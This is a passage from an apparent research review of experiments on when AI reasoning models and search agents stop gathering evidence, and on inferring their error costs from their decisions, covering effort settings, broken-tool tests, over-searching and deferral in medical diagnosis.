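A setting that the observer may not see can also change how long a model reasons. *Exstill* (2026) notes that providers sell reasoning effort as an adjustable setting, which for OpenAI's models runs from "none" to "max". In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, GPT-5's reasoning at each step cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning also cost about three times as much when one of the options it was choosing between was the default.

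The setting doesn't always have this effect. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found that OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B wrote almost the same number of tokens on arithmetic problems at low, medium and high effort. They suggest that the setting limits how much a model may write, while training determines how it divides its reasoning between problems.

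### Counting letters one at a time

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, gave seven models a task much like the document example. Each turn of a conversation showed one letter, and at the end the model had to identify which of two target letters had appeared more often. As with the documents, only the difference between the two counts matters, so the model should weight every letter equally.

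The standard sequence had 40 letters. Xue and colleagues varied the length from 20 to 60 and the split between the two letters from 21–19 to 24–16, and sometimes mixed in other letters as distractors. At every turn before the last, they filled in the model's reply as "WAIT", so the model saw every letter and could not choose when to stop gathering evidence. After the last letter, the model either answered at once or first reasoned for up to 4,096 tokens.

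When the models answered immediately, they did about as well as guessing. To find out why, Xue and colleagues estimated how strongly the letter at each position influenced the model's answer. The last few letters had by far the most influence, and those in the middle had very little. When the models reasoned first, they did better at every length and every split, and the letters had almost equal influence across positions.

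This matters for the assumption that an agent accumulates evidence. Suppose a search agent has found seven documents that support "yes" and five that support "no", but the last three all supported "no". An observer would record a lead of two for "yes", but an agent that answers without reasoning might be leaning towards "no".

The models seem to have equalised the weights by going through the letters again. In the trials that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models wrote down intermediate counts as they did this and used those counts to answer. The researchers didn't test whether the models had already formed a hidden count while first reading, so they can't rule out that reasoning only made such a count easier to use.

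In every model, reasoning grew much longer as the number of letters increased. The closeness of the counts had a much smaller effect on length, and distractors had almost none.

A diffusion model would explain these results incorrectly, because it attributes a long decision to weak evidence or a high threshold. The longer sequences had larger leads (two letters out of 20, four out of 40 and six out of 60), and the extra tokens mostly came from having more letters to recount. Recounting belongs in $T_0$, the part of a response time that isn't spent deciding. Researchers can usually treat a person's $T_0$ as unrelated to the amount of evidence, but here it grows with every item.

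The distortion could be larger in a search agent. Suppose an agent rereads all its documents each time it decides whether to continue. A search that ends 2–0 takes three readings (one document, then two), while a search that ends 7–5 takes 78. Both end at a lead of two, but the longer search has six times as many calls and 26 times as much reading.

The models reasoned for longer when the counts were closer. Although this effect of the split was weaker, it is the one that resembles a human response time. A researcher could isolate it by comparing only sequences of the same length.

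In a second experiment, the models played ten games of 20 letters in a row without reasoning. They could answer early, and after each game they learned whether they had been right. They waited for all 20 letters in about 88% of games, which was sensible because waiting cost them nothing. But they became less accurate over the ten games while growing more confident, and they relied even more on the last letter. Practice with feedback is one reason to think that people in the dots task had found good thresholds, and it didn't have that effect here. (The models were fairly small, with at most 12 billion parameters active for each token, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.)

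### Reasoning length and human response times

De Varda and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem, ranging from arithmetic to puzzles that require inferring a rule from coloured grids. MIT News reports that the models wrote the most on the problems that took people longest. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between the number of tokens it wrote and human response times averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind and was 0.97 between kinds. The lower figure is more informative because the higher one comes from only seven points, one for each kind of problem.

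Longer problems take longer to read, so the match could come from length alone, as most of the effect did in the letter task. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, checked this with 120 people and 160 very short stories. Each story gave a beginning and an end, and the task was to choose which of two explanations connected them better. Text length correlated 0.67 with human response times. After controlling for text length, the token counts of all seven reasoning models still correlated with response times, at 0.23 to 0.55.

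Arthur also found that a single run gives a noisy measure. When GPT-OSS-20B answered every item 25 times with some randomness, its average token counts correlated 0.55 with human times, compared with 0.41 for one run without randomness.

Several other results point the same way:

- Hu and Wang compared easier and harder versions of arithmetic problems, such as adding two numbers or three. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more on the harder version.
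- In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), both human response times and reasoning length rose with the difficulty of decisions about moderating online content.
- *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, found that token use rose roughly exponentially with the difficulty of a question in essentially every model.

Reasoning length doesn't always track human response times. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general relation between the two on invented words, although OpenAI's o4-mini showed one. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people judged how likely various conclusions were. Reasoning length correlated at up to 0.50 with how much people disagreed about an item, but at no more than 0.25 with how long they took. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for longer about sentences that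 people find hard to follow, but it also used roughly 1,000 tokens, and sometimes 3,000, on simple control sentences.

Together, these studies suggest that reasoning length reflects difficulty and not only the amount of text, which makes it useful for ranking questions by difficulty. To infer costs, an observer also needs to know how a model decides that it has done enough, because people and models can find the same problems hard but stop for different reasons.

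In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) looked for such a difference in de Varda's data by comparing attempts at the same problem. On the coloured-grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. Some people gave up after a few changes to the grid. Models that were making no progress kept writing and used words like "wait" and "actually" more often.

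The data contain only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so the comparison is between different models. A weaker model might both write more and fail more often. On a test of relational reasoning, the direction of the effect in models also depended on the method of analysis.

If models do persist where people give up, Wang suggests two explanations. The models may expect more from further reasoning, or training may have favoured long answers whether or not the length helps. Wang proposes randomly assigning different token budgets to repeated runs of the same model. If accuracy stops rising as the budget grows but the model still uses all of it, either tokens cost the model almost nothing or it isn't weighing them against accuracy.

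### Answers that settle before the reasoning ends

In the dots task, the only delay between a person's decision and their key press is the time it takes to move a finger, but a reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens after settling on its answer.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning after every sentence and made it answer immediately, to see when its answer last changed. For Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

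Apart from brief changes that soon reversed, the answer stayed the same throughout in 67% of multiple-choice questions but only 24% of mathematics problems. In two tasks closer to what a search agent does, Qwen3-4B kept essentially the same search query in 63% of cases and the same choice of tool in 99%. So the reasoning before a tool call may contain very little information about how the model chose the tool.

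The effort setting had a large effect on how much GPT-OSS-20B wrote after the last change. On the mathematics problems, it wrote about 1,440 more tokens at high effort and 470 at medium.

An answer can settle early even in an agent that stops at exactly the right point, so this later reasoning may not be redundant, although Datta and colleagues regard much of it that way. For example, a document agent that waits for a lead of four needs 9.35 calls on average. By a calculation like the one for the gambler's ruin, at least 4.4 of those calls come after its favoured answer has changed for the last time. The agent can't know in advance that its answer won't change again, and by continuing it gets the answer right 97% of the time, compared with 70% if it had answered after one document.

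A stopping method that doesn't depend on hindsight gives better evidence of redundancy. Datta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from Qwen3-4B's internal activations, whether its current answer would be its final one. Stopping when the classifier was confident saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. For the full length to be optimal, avoiding an error would have to be worth at least 500/0.02, or 25,000, tokens to the model. It seems more likely that the model habitually writes more than it needs to.

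How much a model reasons after its first answer also depends on what else is in the conversation. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compared models' reasoning on the same mathematics problems, presented alone and after a long stretch of other text. With the extra text, models wrote 12% less before stating a first candidate answer and 36% less afterwards. A search agent's conversation gets longer with every document, so the agent may check its answers less as the search goes on. An observer who measured tokens could mistake this reduced checking for a falling threshold.

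More capable models don't necessarily stop closer to the point where they find the answer. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) divided the step at which the correct answer first appeared by the total number of steps. Neither a more extensively trained model nor a more capable one had a substantially higher ratio than a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Fitting an accumulation model

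Instead of relying on the length of an AI model's reasoning, researchers can fit its choices with a model of how evidence accumulates. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, using a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others show it half the time. The player presses buttons for between two and 15 rounds, then names the one that usually shows red. The number of rounds is fixed, so the game doesn't measure when a player would stop gathering evidence, but it does separate choosing which evidence to gather from drawing a conclusion from it.

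Ideal play would win 67.8% of games. People and the best language models each won about 61%. Longer reasoning cut the models' losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but cut those from poor choices of button by only 3.0. Yet GPT-OSS-20B reasoned longer when choosing buttons, using about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per choice, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for its conclusion.

Guiomar and colleagues then fitted a model with a memory parameter, which measures whether a player gives too much weight to early or late evidence. The fitted model reproduced the choices of people and language models well, and longer reasoning moved the language models towards the human pattern. They also found GPT-OSS-20B's internal activations followed the belief changes the fitted model predicted. This supports using accumulation models for AI agents that reason at length. However, a researcher should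 estimate how an agent weights its evidence before using a count of documents to measure its belief.

### Choosing a measure

For an agent that searches, tool calls are usually the best unit of response time. Each call can bring in new evidence, earlier calls remain in the model's context, and a slow server doesn't change the count. If the agent launches several searches at once, the observer should count rounds of searches, because the agent can stop only between rounds. Calls that return very different amounts of evidence are harder to compare. An agent may also stop because its recent searches found nothing useful.

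The number of reasoning tokens is a suitable measure of response time for a reasoning model that has all its evidence in the prompt. The observer should compare questions with the same number of items, keep the effort setting and the rest of the conversation fixed, and average the token counts over several runs. An observer who can interrupt the model should also record when its answer last changed, and treat that as the earliest point it might have decided.

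A model that answers directly has no stopping point to measure. An observer can still apply Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's answers-only test to it if they have results from several environments with different stakes.

Measuring response time in seconds is useful when the task has a real deadline and the harness gives the model the time. If the harness doesn't, a slow server can push the agent past a deadline it couldn't see, and the cutoff time is then not evidence about its costs.

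## Experiments on when AI agents stop searching

Counting an agent's tool calls shows when it stopped searching, but not why. An agent that answers after seven searches may have decided that more would be pointless, or it may have noticed that it had one action left. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by giving agents a search tool that sometimes broke. The agents nearly always recognised useless results, but most agents rarely stopped because of them.

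### A search tool that fails on schedule

The questions came from HotpotQA, a public set of questions that each need facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. For each question, the agent could search ten paragraphs, including those two. It could take up to eight actions, each of which was a search, a keyword lookup in the current article or the final answer, so it could see at most seven results before answering.

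The researchers simulated a tool failure by replacing a result with a paragraph from a different question. They used six schedules of failure. The tool worked throughout in one and failed throughout in another. In three more, it failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered. In the sixth, it worked for two results and then failed for good. An agent does badly if it gives up at the first useless result when the tool is about to recover, or if it keeps searching when the tool won't recover.

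If an agent knew these schedules and thought them equally likely, it would put the chance that the tool was permanently broken at 25% if the first result was a failure, 33% after a second failure, 50% after a third and 100% after a fourth. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the schedules, but an agent that learns from its results should still trust the tool less with each failure.

This decision differs from the one in the document example because useless results suggest that the tool can provide no more evidence, without favouring "yes" or "no". The agent should then settle for what it already knows, as an agent should when its documents are split ten against ten.

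After each result, Zhang and colleagues copied the conversation so far and asked the agent, on the copy, whether the result was useful or useless. They then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence the search. On further copies, they asked the three smallest models to estimate their chance of success if they carried on and if they answered immediately. They could then compare an agent's ratings and estimates with what it did.

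The experiments covered seven agents. Four were open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Two were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The last was Search-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to search using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes.

### Comparing searches at the same step

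Zhang and colleagues had planned to test whether agents answer more often after four or five failures in a row than after one or two. But when a tool is broken from the start, the run of failures grows with time, which can make an agent that stops at a fixed time appear to respond to the failures. A simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action scored +0.5 on this test.

They therefore compared searches of the same length, using what they call the time-matched contrast:

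$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results judged useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest judged useless, an earlier one useful})$$

Both probabilities are for the same step, and the contrast is averaged over decisions after three to six results. It excludes the final action, when the agent has to answer or fail.

For example, two searches might each return five results. In one, the agent judges all five useless. In the other, it judges only the second useful. The table shows what four simple agents would do next.

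| What makes the agent answer | All five useless | Second one useful | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five results have arrived | Answers | Answers | 0 |
| Only one action is left | Continues | Continues | 0 |
| Five useless results in a row | Answers | Continues | +1 |
| An earlier result was useful | Continues | Answers | −1 |

An agent that stops based on elapsed time or waits for the deadline behaves the same in both searches, so its contrast is zero. An agent that stops after enough useless results in a row has a positive contrast, because the useful result interrupted the run in the second search. An agent that stops in response to earlier useful evidence has a negative contrast. Averaging over several steps makes the contrasts less extreme. For example, the agent that needs five useless results in a row wouldn't answer after three or four in either search, and it scored +0.38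 in simulation.

A negative contrast isn't necessarily a mistake, since an agent that has found something useful has more to base an answer on. To check whether the effect of useful results was masking a response to useless ones, the researchers fitted a model that estimated the two effects separately. Each further useless result lowered the three smallest models' chance of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02.

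The contrast also can't detect thresholds that are too high for the budget. A simulated agent that needed seven useless results in a row before stopping scored zero, just like one that followed the clock. But a threshold of seven can't explain the behavior of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When Zhang and colleagues permanently broke the tool and allowed sixteen actions without mentioning the limit, these models answered only 16 and 13 of 300 questions, respectively.

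### Accurate judgments that don't lead to stopping

Where the researchers recorded agents' judgments, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284. When the researchers forced it to answer all 284 at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

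The agents weren't calling everything useless. When a search first returned a paragraph containing a needed fact, four of the five models that the researchers checked called it useful 77% to 98% of the time. (Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time.)

The agents' stated expectations didn't explain their persistence either. With a broken tool, Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering immediately. By Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates, answering was the better choice at 595 decision points, but the model answered at only 32 of them. Asking an agent how confident it is may not be enough to separate its beliefs from its costs.

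In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer the rival explanation that agents judge search results less objectively when the search was their own. They showed models 245 sets of irrelevant search results, presented either as the outcome of the model's own search or as reference material. The correct response was to search again instead of opening one of the pages. GPT-4.1 searched again 20% of the time when the results were presented as its own and 59% of the time when they were presented as reference material. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 66% and 87% of the time, respectively.

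However, that experiment scored the model's next action, not its judgment of the search results. A model that knew the search results were irrelevant but opened a page anyway would have produced the same scores, and *From Inertia to Objectivity* describes agents doing this. The findings are therefore compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, who asked for the judgment separately. They are also hard to explain by costs, because the evidence and the cost of another search were the same in both conditions.

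The agents' persistence in the broken-tool experiment may have been reasonable, because the basic prompt didn't mention a limit on actions or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong. If searching carries no penalty and there is no deadline, an agent loses nothing by trying again. So the researchers changed what they told the agents.

### Permission, deadlines, prices and rules

The table shows the time-matched contrast for the four open models under each condition. Stopping tracked the accumulation of useless results only where this contrast is clearly positive.

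| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic prompt | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission and a stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Stated budget and a price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Permission and a stated stopping rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
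| Rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

When the tool was permanently broken, telling the models that they could also answer from their own knowledge raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 3% to 29% and Qwen3-8B's from 1% to 20%. These two models had probably persisted in part because they hadn't been told they could answer without evidence. But Qwen3-8B now gave up too readily. When the tool was set to recover after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. This permission made little difference to the other two models.

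The researchers next told the agents that they had eight actions and that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and showed them a running count of actions left. The three smallest models tended to wait until the last action to answer. With a broken tool, 51% to 79% of their answers came at the eighth action. When the researchers doubled the budget, the median answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth for all three models. Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls per question rose from 7.0 to 14.4, while its success rate went from 5.7% to 5.0%.

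Qwen3-32B behaved differently, becoming more likely to answer as time passed, whatever it had found. It typically answered at the sixth action with the smaller budget and the seventh with the larger one. It scored +0.32 on the flawed test, which made it look as if it were responding to the failures, but its time-matched contrast was zero.

In the condition with a search penalty, a right answer earned one point, a wrong or missing answer earned nothing, and each search or lookup deducted 0.05 points. A search was therefore worth making only if it raised the chance of a right answer by at least five percentage points. The three smallest models still answered at the deadline. Qwen3-32B's decisions to stop partly followed its judgments, although the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared searches on the same question.

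The price had a large effect on Claude Haiku 4.5. With a broken tool, it now answered on 98.5% of questions, and its average success across the six schedules rose from 52% to 66%, though fixes to formatting problems between the two runs may account for some of the gain. The price made the model stop sooner but did not make it base that decision on the evidence. At the same step, it was hardly more likely to answer when the tool had been broken from the start than when the tool had started failing at the third result.

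The prompt told agents to answer from their own knowledge after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed this rule. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. The three smallest models failed to stop at five even when the harness displayed the count at every step, so they hadn't simply lost track.

Finally, the harness applied the rule itself by removing every action except answering after five useless judgments in a row. This guarantees a positive contrast, so the change in success is more informative. Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points in the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B also typically answered at the sixth action under both budgets.

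However, the rule suits tools that recover quickly or not at all. When the tool recovered only after five failures, enforcing the rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate by 21 percentage points and Qwen3-32B's by 14. An agent that expects late recoveries may do better to persist, so an observer needs to know what the agent expects before calling its persistence a mistake.

The pattern held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task. It also held in a harder test where the useless paragraphs were on the right topic. The open models classified these paragraphs as useless 84% to 97% of the time, and after classifying five paragraphs as useless, they answered 2% to 23% of questions.

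Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all these failures were artificial. Real tools also return partial, outdated or wrong information, which can be harder to recognise. They tested the two Claude models in fewer conditions than the open models. An agent's reports of its beliefs may also be inaccurate.

### Fitting a cost to a deadline

Suppose an observer who doesn't know about the budget sees one of the three smallest models answer after seven useless results, and tries to explain the stop by the cost of a call. The observer assumes that the agent starts with even odds that the tool works, and that a working tool returns something useful half the time. Each useless result halves the odds, so after seven they are 1 to 128. If the agent stops because another search is no longer worth its cost, that cost must roughly equal the small benefit the agent still expects from searching.

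With sixteen actions, the same model answers after fifteen useless results, when the odds that the tool works are 1 to 32,768. The expected benefit of another search and the implied cost of a call are then both about 250 times smaller. (If a working tool helped only 30% of the time, the factor would be 16.) The observer would conclude that the agent now cared far less about the cost of searching, or far more about errors, even though only the number of permitted actions had changed.

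An observer who knows the budget can make a better inference. If calls have no sampling cost, an agent with a known deadline loses nothing by waiting until its last action, so a sampling cost of zero explains the model's behaviour under both budgets.

The three smallest models also waited when each call reduced their score. With a permanently broken tool, their answers from memory were right only 12% to 15% of the time, so two more searches at 0.05 points each used up most of an answer's expected value. Either the models gave little weight to the points, or they didn't use the deduction in deciding when to stop. When they stopped is consistent with both explanations, so inferring costs by deducting points for each call would fail for these models.

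Tests of whether agents know when to give up can have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed search budget can act as a deadline, and they point out that *Agentic Abstention*, a benchmark by Luo, Wen and Wang, uses one. An agent might therefore score highly on such a test only because it can count its remaining actions.

A researcher can also describe an agent's stopping rule without inferring any costs. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that gives research agents misleading evidence, treats an agent as a process that uses its history to choose between searching again and stopping, and doesn't assume that the process is optimal. Such a description doesn't specify the agent's objectives, but it must include the budget to predict what happens when the budget changes.

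### Whether better models stop on the evidence

Most of the results so far come from small open models, and stronger ones may do better. Results from Claude Sonnet 5 give some support for this. Zhang and colleagues hadn't saved most of the model's judgments, so they compared its behavior under different schedules of tool failure instead. At the same step, Claude Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the tool had been broken from the start than when it had started failing at the third result (95% confidence interval 5 to 18 points).

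This is a sizeable effect, since the enforced rule produced a difference of only 8 to 19 points on the same measure in the four open models. But Claude Sonnet 5 was far from consistent. When the rule was not enforced, it used up its budget without answering on 29 of 65 questions where the rule had stepped in during a separate run. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 282 of 284, so two models from the same company can have very different stopping rules.

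When its tool was broken, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with its reasoning mode on, compared with 11% with it off. When the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model with reasoning on answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes agents stop earlier regardless of the evidence.

That may be too strong. The model typically answered at its third action, after two useless results. A threshold of about two useless results would produce much the same behaviour, and the time-matched contrast can't detect a threshold that low because it begins after the third result. The estimate for this model is also very uncertain (interval −0.18 to +0.17). When the researchers also stated the budget, the comparison of schedules suggested that some of the model's stops depended on the evidence, but that comparison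 was based on only a few late decisions.

Search-R1 was trained to search on HotpotQA questions. When its search tool was broken, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%. It was no more likely to answer when the tool had been failing for longer. Its judgments of search results were also much less useful than those of the other agents, because it called 89% of real results useless.

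Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, added eight paraphrased copies of a claim to a large collection of Wikipedia passages. Search-R1's average fell from 2.49 searches per question to about 1.9, with almost the same drop whether the claim was true or false. Yang and colleagues explain that Search-R1 stops once a passage states an answer. An observer counting documents might see several that agree and infer that the agent stopped because their number had reached a threshold, when one document would have been enough.

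They also tested how false claims affected three agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. When an agent had retrieved the passage containing the true answer, eight copies of the false claim misled it in 25% to 34% of cases, and one copy in 27% to 39%. The copies misled the agents mainly by pushing the true passage out of the search results. The agents don't seem to have counted each copy as further evidence, whereas an accumulation model adds up the evidence from each document.

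In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents built on a wider range of strong models. They gave eight model configurations programming tasks with obstacles that only a person could remove, such as files the agent had no permission to edit. The agents had 80 steps and took between seven and eight, on average, to collect enough evidence that they needed help. They collected that evidence in 98.6% of these runs, but in 33.5% they carried on until the 80 steps ran out.

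Giving the agents a tool for asking a human to take over cut the share that ran out of budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The new tool changed neither the obstacle nor the price of a step. It gave agents an accepted way to leave a task unfinished, much as permission to answer from memory did in the HotpotQA experiment. An observer who took the earlier persistence as a sign that steps cost the agents almost nothing would have been surprised by how readily most of them stopped. The effect also varied between models, and Qwen3-Coder-30B hardly used the tool at all. (Here the researchers decided what counted as enough evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents themselves had recognised the impasse.)

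Training may also help agents judge when to stop. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a model before and after training on tasks with hidden rules. In one example, the model had to find the best of 14 options and paid a fee to inspect each one. Both versions found the same leading option early. The untrained version inspected all 14 and lost more in fees than the option was worth. The trained version stopped after eight, reasoning that another inspection would be worth the fee only if it revealed a much better option. Inferring an agent's costs from when it stops assumes that the agent weighs the fee against the likely gain in this way, but this is a single example and the price was explicit.

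Given these results, an observer can't safely assume that all AI agents ignore their evidence, or that the newest ones don't. Zhang and colleagues used two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-sol, to label other agents' judgments, but didn't test when those models stop searching. An observer who wants to infer a model's costs would first need to run the same-step comparison on that model.

### Searching too much and answering too soon

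A broken tool is an extreme case. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) studied models with working search tools. Half of its 1,188 questions were unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Across nine models, adding search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the average share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%.

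The researchers also raised the maximum number of search rounds for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven rounds, but it kept getting worse at recognising unanswerable ones.

Whether an agent searches too much normally depends on what a search costs. Xie and colleagues count a search as equal to 500 generated tokens, based on typical prices, but nothing shows that the models value searches this way. The growing number of answers to unanswerable questions is a problem even if searches are free. An ideal decision maker can ignore extra evidence, so more evidence should never make its decisions worse on average. The models must therefore be using the evidence badly, unless answering an unanswerable question doesn't count as an error for them.

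Training can make a search agent less likely to decline to answer when it lacks evidence. A common reward for search agents gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, so a wrong answer scores the same as declining to answer. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and tested it on questions whose supporting evidence they had deleted. Within 100 training steps, the model went from declining to answer 47% of these questions to declining between 3% and 14%.

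Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini became less likely to decline an unanswerable question if the earlier questions in the conversation had been answerable. Prompts that encouraged models to consider declining raised the average rate of correct refusals from 50% to between 60% and 63%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by one or two percentage points. An observer could therefore infer quite different error costs for the same model from two sets of logs if the prompts or earlier questions differed.

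Agents can also stop too soon. Search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of the searches evaluated by the benchmark SeekBench, according to *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing software documentation.

Long searches are just as easy to misread. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 830 difficult questions, using a fixed collection of documents that people had marked as relevant or not. The least accurate agent, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33 searches, while the most accurate, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% correctly with a median of 14. An observer who took long searches as a sign of caution would conclude that gpt-oss-120b gave more weight to avoiding mistakes than GLM 5.1 did.

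Each agent's unsuccessful searches were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as its successful ones, and between 77.5% and 93.6% of all search steps found no new relevant document. Liu and colleagues don't regard this simply as a failure to stop. In about half or more of each agent's unsuccessful searches, the agent kept looking because it had never found a document that contained the answer.

Whether the agents should have given up sooner depends on their chances of success. Most of the decisive documents they found turned up early, but on 4% to 10% of questions an agent found its first one only after 25 searches. Continuing that long makes sense only if searches take little time and effort, so here too the observer needs to know what the agent expected to find.

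## Experiments that recover error costs from the answers of AI models

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models how likely a patient was to have a medical condition, and separately asked them for a diagnosis. They then estimated which error costs would best explain the diagnoses, given the stated probabilities. The models had no search tools, so the data don't show when they would stop gathering evidence. But the models could decline to diagnose, which is similar to deciding that the evidence isn't good enough yet.

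### Working backwards from diagnoses

For each patient, the model read a short description, such as an age group and some heart test results. In one conversation it gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In another it read the same description and was asked whether it could make a decision, and then what it would decide if it had to. Yamin and colleagues counted a "no" to the first question as deferring.

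They assumed three costs: $c_{FP}$ for diagnosing illness in a healthy patient (a false positive), $c_{FN}$ for missing an illness (a false negative) and $c_D$ for deferring. If the patient is ill with probability $p$, the expected costs of the three options are

$$\text{ill: } (1-p)\,c_{FP} \qquad \text{healthy: } p\,c_{FN} \qquad \text{defer: } c_D$$

Suppose a false positive costs 5, a false negative costs 20 and deferring costs 1. Deferring then has the lowest expected cost whenever the probability of illness is between 5% and 80%. An observer who knew those two limits could work out the relative costs. At 80%, a diagnosis of illness has a one-in-five chance of being a false positive, and this risk is as bad as deferring, so a false positive costs five times as much as deferring. At 5%, a diagnosis of no illness has a one-in-twenty chance of being a false negative, and this risk is also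 as bad as deferring, so a false negative costs 20 times as much as deferring.

Language models don't switch this sharply, so Yamin and colleagues used a logit model. This is the formula for noisy choices from the beads task, with expected costs (as negative numbers) in place of values and $\beta$ for the amount of noise. With the costs above, $\beta = 1$ and a 30% chance of illness, a language model that followed this formula would defer 92% of the time and diagnose illness in most of the remaining cases. The estimated costs are the ones that make the observed decisions most probable.

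Doubling all three costs and $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged, so the data determine only the ratios between the costs. Yamin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, so the overall size of the estimated costs shows how reliably the model picks the lowest-cost option, not how much a mistake matters to it.

The four tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease from hospital records, diabetes from a national health survey, and fever and colic in children from cases generated by probability models that clinicians had specified. The language models were GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

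In some of these tasks, the models deferred almost every time, which makes it hard to compare the two kinds of error. If a model's stated probabilities run from 10% to 70% and it always defers, then deferring must cost it less than 0.1 times as much as a false negative and less than 0.3 times as much as a false positive. But a false negative could still cost it more or less than a false positive.

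### How well the implied costs matched the decisions

To measure consistency, Yamin and colleagues used each probability and the implied costs to find the option with the lowest expected cost, then checked whether the model had chosen it. They did the same with the costs the models gave when asked. The table shows the percentage of decisions that matched.

| Language model | Costs the model reported | Implied costs, basic prompt | Implied costs, model's own probability in the prompt | Implied costs, true probability in the prompt |
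| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5, high | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 98.8 |

The implied costs explain most decisions under the basic prompt, but the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they used for scoring. A model that hardly varies its choice can also easily score high, since one that always defers would match its implied costs every time, whatever its reasons. In the diabetes task, GPT-5 at minimal effort matched its implied costs in 98.6% of cases and its reported costs in none. That would happen if it nearly always deferred and its reported costs never favoured deferring.

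When the prompt included the probability that the model had given earlier, the match rose to between 85% and 100% and the models deferred less often. A model that was already weighing this probability against fixed costs should have behaved as before. One possible explanation is that the prompt presented the number as an estimate without a source, so a model could reasonably have taken it as a second opinion. Another is that the models weren't making much use of the probability until it appeared in the prompt.

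Other evidence suggests that stated probabilities leave out some of a model's information. If a stated probability reflected all of a model's information about a patient, then among patients given the same probability, the model would be no more likely to diagnose illness in those who were ill than in those who were not. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that models' actions reveal information about the diagnosis beyond what their stated probabilities contain.

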